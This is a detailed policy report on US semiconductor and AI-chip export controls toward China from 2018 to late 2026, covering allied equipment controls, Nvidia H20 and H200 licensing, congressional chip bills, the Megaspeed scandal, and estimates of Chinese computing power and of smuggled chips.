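American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead in machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, but Japan's Tokyo Electron sells many similar machines. The United States therefore needed Japan to join its export controls, as well as the Netherlands, home of ASML.

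Printing machines project a pattern onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet ones use 193. Trump's officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales of the extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and it has never let ASML ship one there. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Balancing the Ledger* that the lack of these machines should in principle keep China from making chips of the two- and three-nanometre generations.

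China could still make fairly advanced chips with the older machines. A factory can print finer lines than a single pass would allow by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. This takes longer and ruins more chips, but it works down to about the seven-nanometre generation. The Biden administration therefore wanted to restrict the better deep ultraviolet machines as well, but only the Netherlands and Japan could do so fully.

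Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines from September. Neither country's rules named China. The United States had acted alone for most of a year, and Chinese factories used that time to buy equipment. Nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023 went to China.

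CSIS pointed out that all 27 European Union member states would have to agree before the European Commission could impose its own export controls, so American officials negotiated with the Dutch directly. In January 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the chip and equipment rules to Macau, explaining that goods could pass from there to mainland China.

### December 2024: memory and more machines

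On 2 December 2024 BIS issued another large package of controls. Its stated aim, quoted by the law firm Thompson Hine, was to "further impair" China's ability to produce advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, and 140 additions to the Entity List. Many of the additions were Chinese companies that make chipmaking machines, which suggests that BIS now worried about China replacing its foreign suppliers as well as buying from them. Others were suppliers and shell companies that officials suspected of passing goods to Huawei or SMIC.

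The package also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies such as Huawei needed to make their own AI processors competitive. The controls applied to stacks with a bandwidth of more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory package, which included every stack then in production. Most of the supply came from South Korea, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule again. The controls did not apply to memory already packaged with a permitted processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

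The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) created two more versions of the rule. One covered certain foreign-made equipment bound for China, and the other covered foreign-made goods for 16 listed Chinese companies. The bureau exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the equipment version, and The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) links the exemption to the controls those governments had adopted themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. A government could therefore choose between restricting its own companies and having Washington do it. Allies might reasonably call that coercion, although the Dutch and the Japanese kept control of their own licensing, which was probably what they most wanted.

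The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals with uses in chips and weapons.

### Pressure from Congress

Members of Congress mostly complained that BIS was doing too little. In June 2019, a month after BIS listed Huawei, Trump told Xi Jinping that American companies could keep selling some products to Huawei, and many members in both parties feared a repeat of the ZTE deal. They kept pressing the issue after Biden took office. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* describes several bills that would have required the Commerce Department to certify that certain conditions were met before removing Huawei from the Entity List. The competition bill that the Senate passed 68 to 32 in June 2021 included a similar requirement.

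In December 2022 Congress used the defence bill to bar federal agencies, from 2027, from buying products that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory manufacturers. Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn led the effort. In September 2023, after Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, House Republicans led by Foreign Affairs chairman Michael McCaul asked BIS to cut off Huawei and SMIC completely. A year later the House passed a bill to let BIS control remote access, but the Senate did not take it up.

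Not everyone in Congress was pushing in that direction. A comment BIS published in 2023 came from a member who had heard from a constituent that the rules were too broad and would leave a gap for foreign and Chinese suppliers to fill. The member supported protecting national security but wanted the rules to go no further than that. Other members surely heard the same from chip companies in their states, but such complaints rarely became bills.

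Sullivan called the administration's approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest. BIS expanded the controls every year. Even so, the Congressional Research Service found that much was still open to China in 2025, including some advanced chips under licence, computing from third parties, older generations of chip technology, open-source research, and training for Chinese staff. Hawks saw these as loopholes, while a chip company could see them as evidence that the administration had kept its word.

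By 2024 Congress was also worried about exports of AI models. In May the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–3 for a bill that would have given BIS clear authority to control them. The bill never became law, and BIS imposed controls under the authority it already had.

### The AI Diffusion rule, January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier BIS rules had covered China and a list of other countries. The new rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Officials wanted to stop diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to buyers barred from having them, and to keep the largest AI data centres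 in the United States or in countries they trusted.

BIS divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. Everyone else faced limits. Most of these countries could each receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. A company could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards its country's limit. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States and the 18 partner countries.

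BIS also introduced controls on the weights of closed AI models (Mayer Brown, 2025). Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model might therefore try to obtain someone else's weights. BIS required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the Treasury Department had banned American investment in Chinese AI developers. Its default was to refuse licences for buyers outside the trusted countries.

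BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful open one, since there was little point in restricting models weaker than those already freely available. This limit was sensible, but it meant that other developers could weaken the control by publishing strong models. If a Chinese laboratory published one, American companies could export closed models up to that level, and the rule could not have stopped the laboratory from publishing.

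Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and warned that it would weaken American companies abroad. The European Commission objected that only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the trusted countries, although the EU is a single market. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle group with Saudi Arabia and India. Critics also argued that countries short of American chips would turn to Chinese ones. Supporters could answer that China had few chips to spare and that the limits were far above what most countries would order. Both arguments relied on guesses about demand several years ahead.

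The Diffusion rule differed politically from the earlier ones because it restricted sales to friendly governments and came from an administration with a week left in office. The 2022 and 2023 rules had mostly hurt Chinese buyers and the American companies that sold to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply, so Trump's appointees would be in charge before most of the requirements applied. They rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before the deadline.

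## The fight over selling AI chips to China, 2025 and 2026

From 2018 to 2024 the Commerce Department repeatedly tightened its chip export controls, and Congress mostly complained that it was moving too slowly. In Donald Trump's second term the administration started to loosen the controls, and members of both parties tried to pass laws limiting the exports a president could allow. Republicans held both houses, so such a law could pass only if enough of them opposed their own president.

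The first change mostly affected countries other than China. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of friendly governments by placing them in a second tier. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a sale of its newest chips to a Saudi state-backed company. BIS promised a replacement rule and meanwhile warned exporters about signs that chips were being diverted. The limits on sales to China stayed in force, so the withdrawal caused less trouble in Congress than what came next.

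### The H20, April to August 2025

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall just under the 2023 limits on chips for China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China in return for permission to sell them. He said he had first asked for 20%.

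The payment raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The payment also worried Republicans who had no objection to the money. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the China Select Committee, warned that it set a precedent giving the government an incentive to approve sales that would strengthen Chinese AI.

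*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) called these reversals a marked departure from the long-standing position that national security controls are not negotiable. Trump had departed from it once before, when he lifted the ban on ZTE in 2018 as a favour to Xi Jinping. But that decision concerned one company punished for breaking sanctions, while the H20 was a chip that any Chinese AI developer might want.

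David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, supplied the administration's reasoning for allowing sales. He thought it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, which would leave Washington with some leverage, than to push China into building its own. On this view, strict controls had mainly taken revenue from American companies and given market share to Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. The administration could also point out that the Biden administration had let Nvidia sell the H20 for more than a year.

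Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks the Chinese government more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for something better. Few Chinese customers bought the chip, and the revenue share raised almost nothing.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress's first attempt to intervene was the GAIN AI Act, which Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted in the Senate. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Because AI companies were competing for a limited supply of chips, the bill could have left few to send to China, though it did not ban any sale outright. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones.

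The Senate included the measure in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign to remove it, with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). House and Senate negotiators left it out in December 2025.

The rest of that defence bill was fairly tough on China. The same negotiators kept the limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which the administration supported. The Hill's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* notes that the bill came out two days after the White House released a new national security strategy that dropped Biden-era language casting China as a strategic threat. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the top Democrat on the China Select Committee, said the bill's approach "stands in stark contrast to the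 White House's recent actions".

### The H200, allowed case by case

One of those actions came the same week, in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are far more powerful than the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, which the Biden administration had cut off from China in 2022, but with larger and faster memory.

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers had procedures to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half of its US sales. The administration also replaced the revenue share with a 25% tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. On paper, a tariff on imports avoids the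 constitutional ban on taxing exports, but critics have questioned its legality too.

Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported in January that the administration argued the chips were generations behind the latest technology. The H200 was then one generation behind Blackwell, which Nvidia was selling to American customers. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS, whom Khawam cites, concluded that the certifications would be very hard to verify because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who supports the controls, argued that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe for American security at once, and he wanted to ban all such sales.

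Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms. The first licences came in May. Their number remained secret until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the applications. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be fronts for chip smuggling.

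Approval did not guarantee a sale, however. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The company said the licences had attracted little interest and that the Chinese military had not bought its chips. According to Khawam, Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders, then approved some purchases on condition that the buyers also took Chinese chips. So the number of H200s in China by the autumn depended more on Beijing than on BIS. Mast's figures are still good evidence about American policy, since BIS had approved close to the roughly 900,000 chips that Khawam thought the January cap would permit.

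### Republicans in Congress push back

Two bills appeared around the time of Trump's announcement. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, led one that would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for advanced chips for 30 months. Mast introduced the other, the AI Overwatch Act. It would treat chips much like weapons, requiring the administration to notify Congress before approving a sale to China and allowing Congress to block the sale by vote. It would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

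Most of the bill's cosponsors were Republicans, and the conservative group American Compass praised it as "how America First policy looks". When someone on social media called it an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied "Correct". A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, using similar phrases and, in two cases, the same typo. Several called it a Democratic scheme that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales to China.

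The online publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, but it did not identify who had paid for this one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed the bill publicly, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection with the posts. Mast accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies.

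The committee passed the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Many of the lopsided votes on China since 2018 carried no political risk for members, because the president was indifferent or already agreed with them. This time Republicans voted against the stated policy of a president from their own party while his supporters were attacking them. But this was only a committee vote, and The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026) predicted that Trump would veto the bill if it reached him.

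AI companies were divided. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared selling such chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He had a commercial interest as well as a security argument, since Chinese developers compete with his company. Huang, who argued for open markets, also had a commercial interest, with billions of dollars in possible sales at stake. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, argued that American orders should come first because demand for computing power is high.

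In March the committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. In April it passed a group of export control bills, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from both the White House and the industry. By July the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts were in the manager's amendment to the Senate defence bill, a package of changes that committee leaders have agreed to accept. Getting Overwatch included meant cutting the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office. The administration had not publicly stated its view of the three bills.

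Beijing immediately objected to the US chip curbs. In a statement reported on 17 July, the Chinese government warned that such measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The chip measures then stalled when Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill that week because they opposed its cost and Trump's war in Iran, which was unrelated to chips. The House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that could not pass the Senate.

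### Xi Jinping's state visit, September 2026

The defence bill was still stalled when Xi came to Washington in September 2026. On 23 September the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference with Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey to demand votes on the chip bills. Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren said Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit and that Congress should set the policy by law.

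The White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad, and that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Desai had a point about the Biden years, when Nvidia sold China first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. But Biden's officials restricted the A800 and H800 within a year, whereas Trump's raised the limit to allow a chip as powerful as those Biden had banned. The Trump administration's efforts to stop smugglers from sending Nvidia's more advanced B200 chips through third countries fit Desai's account better.

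Schumer's complaint had a weakness too, because Senate Democrats had blocked the bill that contained the chip measures. They had their own reasons for blocking it, and Republicans could have held separate votes on the chip measures. The episode mostly reversed the partisan roles of 2020, when Trump accused Biden of decades of weakness towards China.

### The remote access rule, November 2026

Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy certain chips could still rent remote access to them in other countries. BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, before the agency had dealt with public comments.

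Suppose a Malaysian company fills a data centre with advanced Nvidia chips and rents them to an AI developer in Beijing. The chips never enter China, so the ordinary ban on sending them there does not apply. Under the new rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the chips need a licence if the data centre provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. Renting through a subsidiary in Singapore does not avoid this requirement, because the location of the ultimate parent company also counts.

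BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Sales to American companies with data centres there are exempt, but exporters must report them. The requirement in effect revived part of the Diffusion rule for those countries, eighteen months after Trump's officials had dropped it. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is subject to the controls unless they can show otherwise, and a third change gave them fewer ways to do so when the designer is not on BIS's approved list.

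Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia that had broken earlier that month. Morrison Foerster said parts of the rule had been generally anticipated, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than the idea behind it. In *Nvidia*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the rule as "good (and overdue) news", though the headline mentioned the risk that Beijing would retaliate.

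### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

The scandal concerned Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert sensitive AI technology to China, and prosecutors have been investigating whether it helped smuggle Nvidia products there. The company has denied wrongdoing. US officials also accuse a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

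Jensen Huang had an undisclosed personal relationship with her. Congress wanted to know whether the relationship had exposed confidential information or made Nvidia less careful about a customer. Huang told senators that he had never given her sensitive information and had not believed she was an intelligence asset. He said the US government had never warned him about her.

Huang stepped down as chief executive in November after the reports appeared, and Nvidia announced his return on 23 November. According to *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker* (Scribner, 2026), Trump had personally intervened with the company's board. Attorney General Todd Blanche supported Trump and implied that there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but left the case against Megaspeed open.

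Several Republicans objected openly. Senators John Cornyn of Texas, John Curtis of Utah and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called for tough oversight in the next Congress. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, asked whether the president had in effect nationalised Nvidia. The commentator Ben Shapiro called the intervention a "political nuclear bomb" that Democrats would exploit. Laura Loomer, one of the influencers who had attacked the AI Overwatch Act in January, now wrote that Huang's return would harm national security.

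Some of these critics cared mainly about China and others about corruption or the damage to their party, which had just lost both houses of Congress. The quarrel also followed disputes over Iran, Israel and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It was therefore weaker evidence of hawkishness than the 42–2 committee vote in January, when Republicans had little to gain from opposing Trump. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump’s Iron Grip on the GOP Is Weakening on Capitol Hill* (2026) treated the questioning of Huang as one way Republicans were defying the president, along with disputes over spending, trade and war.

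Nvidia announced expanded export control and national security programmes on 30 November (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). House members questioned Huang in private for more than eleven hours the next day. On 3 December he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, told anyone looking for bipartisanship that "you have found one" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said national security had been jeopardised and promised to demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Warren agreed about the danger but blamed the administration as well as Nvidia. She said the main questions were how Huang had put security at risk for profit and "why our government let him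 do that". Scott's opening statement did not mention Trump's decisions on the H20 and H200.

Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang acknowledged smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked why the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had become concerned while inspecting Megaspeed's data centres, because people there seemed unwilling to show the inspectors some of the boxes.

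Warren accused him of lying when he said earlier that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion to China. "It was not a lie," he replied. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." A seller can have doubts about a customer without concluding that it is a smuggler, so his two answers are consistent. But belief may not protect a company legally, because US export rules treat awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge of it. Investigators will therefore want to know what Nvidia learned in those inspections and when.

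Warren also asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had understated the risk that the Chinese military would use its chips. Huang said the company had argued that the military was unlikely to depend on American technology. He conceded that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. When he spoke, no trial had tested the accusations against Megaspeed or its former executive.

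### What the three chip bills would do

Negotiators released the final text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 8 December 2026, and it contains all three chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would change the politics of chip sales most, because it would give Congress a formal role in individual licences.

Mast's June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sorts data centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips include the H200. Before approving a sale of these to a Chinese company, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees and wait at least 30 days, or 60 in the summer. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale in that time, BIS could not issue the licence. BIS would have to refuse every application for "restricted" chips, which are more powerful.

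The line between the groups is just above the H200. A chip becomes restricted at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, or at a performance density of 21 if its TPP is at least 1,600. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19.4. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, Mast set much lower limits for automatic refusal, at the levels BIS had used in 2023. He wanted to stop companies from designing new chips to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

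| Chip | TPP | What the June 2026 text would require for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,824 | Notice to Congress |
| Blackwell B200 | About 36,000 | Refusal |
| New chip with the H200's figures | 15,824 | Refusal |
| New chip with the H20's figures | 2,368 | Notice to Congress |

The H20 is within all the limits on computing power, but the text also covers any chip that can read its memory at 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, and the H20 reads its memory at about 4,000. The stricter limits for new chips do not cover memory speed. Khawam wrote that companies could not design future chips around the rules, but a company could still build another chip like the H20 if it accepted congressional review of each sale.

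BIS would have to certify for every licence that the sale would not help the Chinese military, reduce the supply of chips for Americans or damage the American lead in total computing power. The supply condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, but officials instead of chipmakers would judge whether it was met. The bill would cancel all existing licences for covered chips to China, and BIS could not issue new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The strategy would have to address Sacks's main argument by determining whether China would reduce its own chipmaking if it had access to American chips.

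Mast's version would also exempt trusted American cloud companies from some licensing when they build data centres in countries that do not raise the same security concerns. The companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, pass annual checks, and have no more than 10% of their ownership tied to countries of concern. The Diffusion rule had offered large cloud companies something similar.

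A president could still allow sales of the covered chips by vetoing any resolution against them. The procedure comes from the arms export law of 1976, under which Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales, none of which stopped a sale. That system has worked mainly through a practice the law does not require, in which the State Department consults committees privately before it gives formal notice and usually holds back a sale if a senior member objects. The Commerce Department might not do the same for chips, but public notice alone would prevent a repeat of 2026, when Congress learned the size of the approved sales six months after the licences began.

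Opponents also argued that the bill intruded on the president's power over foreign affairs. This objection looks weak, because the president's power to control exports comes from Congress, which has limited it before. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export controls to the stricter arms export system because of worries about China.

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. The version from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location, and exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server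 there, counting the trip in both directions. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore always took longer than that, the exporter would have reason to investigate. The check would not show who was renting the chip.

Technology companies did not want customers to see their products as tools of the US government. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders in September that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control was harmful. Anthropic was an exception among the large AI companies. The council's warning became somewhat less persuasive in December, when Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already developed technology, called Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips. A voluntary system is easier to sell abroad, but smugglers are the customers most likely to refuse it.

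The MATCH Act, which Ricketts introduced with Schumer, Kim and Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, covers the machines that make chips. It would require the Commerce and State departments to press allied governments to stop their companies from supplying equipment to chipmakers in China and other adversary countries. If the allies did not act, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment. In December 2024 BIS had exempted the Netherlands and Japan from such controls because they had rules of their own. The bill would make that exemption depend on how strict those rules were.

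The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which still sells China older machines for printing chips. American industry groups argued that the bill would damage the diplomacy it was meant to support. The risk is real because the 2023 controls depended on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Supporters can answer that those governments agreed to the controls only after years of American pressure, and that Chinese factories used the delay to stock up.

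Congressional negotiators softened the MATCH Act. McGuire, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), said the final text would still ban the use of American technology in exports to China of several important tools that are now allowed. He said the bill would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The licence requirement would put the main idea of the November rule into law, so a later administration could not simply withdraw it.

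### The defence bill in December 2026

By 9 December neither chamber had voted on the final text. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could take it up that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. Both credited the Nvidia scandal with giving the chip measures momentum. But the House committee had voted almost unanimously for Overwatch in January, and senior senators had accepted the three bills in July, four months before the scandal broke.

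The scandal probably did more to remove the last obstacle. Negotiators needed Scott's agreement to put the bills in the defence text, and he gave it in the week of the hearing. A year earlier, Nvidia had entered the same negotiations with a popular chief executive and the support of the White House. In December 2026, few members wanted to be seen helping the company.

After the midterm elections, Republicans also had less time to act. Scissors (2026), in *Last Chance for Republicans on China*, argued that if they failed to pass serious China legislation before Democrats took over, they would have almost nothing to show for two years in control of the government. Two weeks later, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win the AI race.

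Trump could still veto the whole defence bill. In July he had said he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him the voter identification bill.

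## What the chip controls have achieved

Supporters of the chip controls wanted to keep powerful AI from the Chinese military and preserve the American lead in AI. By December 2024 they also wanted to slow China's progress in making its own advanced chips.

By late 2026 researchers had decent estimates of how much computing power China has and how many AI chips Huawei makes. They had rougher measures of how far Chinese AI models lag, and almost no public evidence about the Chinese military. But judging what the controls achieved also requires guessing what China would have bought and built without them, which nobody can observe.

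### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count AI computing power in "H100-equivalents". One unit is the number of 8-bit operations an Nvidia H100 can do per second, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The unit doesn't account for memory speed or software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch calculated these shares from customs records and added Chinese-made chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which sorts chips by owner, reports that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025 and that their share had fallen over time. Google alone held about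 25%.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and an allowance for foreign cloud computing that Chinese companies rent. A second ChinaTalk analyst added up the computing that China's AI industry seems to need and got 2.8 million, while admitting to a good deal of guesswork. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million, and Epoch's figure for Google implies about 20 million.

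| Estimate | China's share of the world total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally, plus Huawei's |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling | About 8% | Adds smuggled chips |
| Epoch AI, by destination, since 2022 | About 10% | Chips that ended up in China, including its own |
| ChinaTalk's 2.7 million, set against 17 to 20 million | 13% to 16% | Adds foreign computing that Chinese companies rent |

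The estimates differ mostly because analysts counted different things. Rented computing is the hardest part to estimate, and ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how Chinese customers use foreign data centres unless cloud companies are required to check who their customers are.

The controls did not cause all of this gap, since American companies also have far more money to spend. *US vs China*, a website that compiles figures from Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies would probably trail by a wide margin even if Nvidia could sell them any of its chips.

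Buyers in China clearly wanted more chips than they got. The licence applications that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026 covered 3.4 million AI chips, more than ChinaTalk estimated China had in total. Exporters may have asked for more than they expected to sell, since asking for more takes little effort. Smuggled chips are better evidence of demand, because buyers may pay one and a half to two times the normal price for them.

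### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

To reach the figure, Epoch's researchers first listed every case of diversion that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these came from two cases, the Megaspeed case and one in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The researchers then assumed that the authorities and the press catch about a quarter of all diversion, which alone would quadruple the total. They discounted the result because some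 allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000.

They based the second estimate on the Chinese black market, multiplying the number of vendors that reporters had found by the number of chips each seemed to sell in a year, which gave about 700,000 chips. They then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
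|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch converted CNAS's estimate to produce the CNAS row. CNAS (2025) counted chips without adjusting for their speed, and estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the AI training computing power China acquired that year.

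The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch modelled the black market largely as CNAS had. Epoch also took its assumption about detection partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the authorities catch half of all smuggling instead of a quarter, the first estimate falls by about half.

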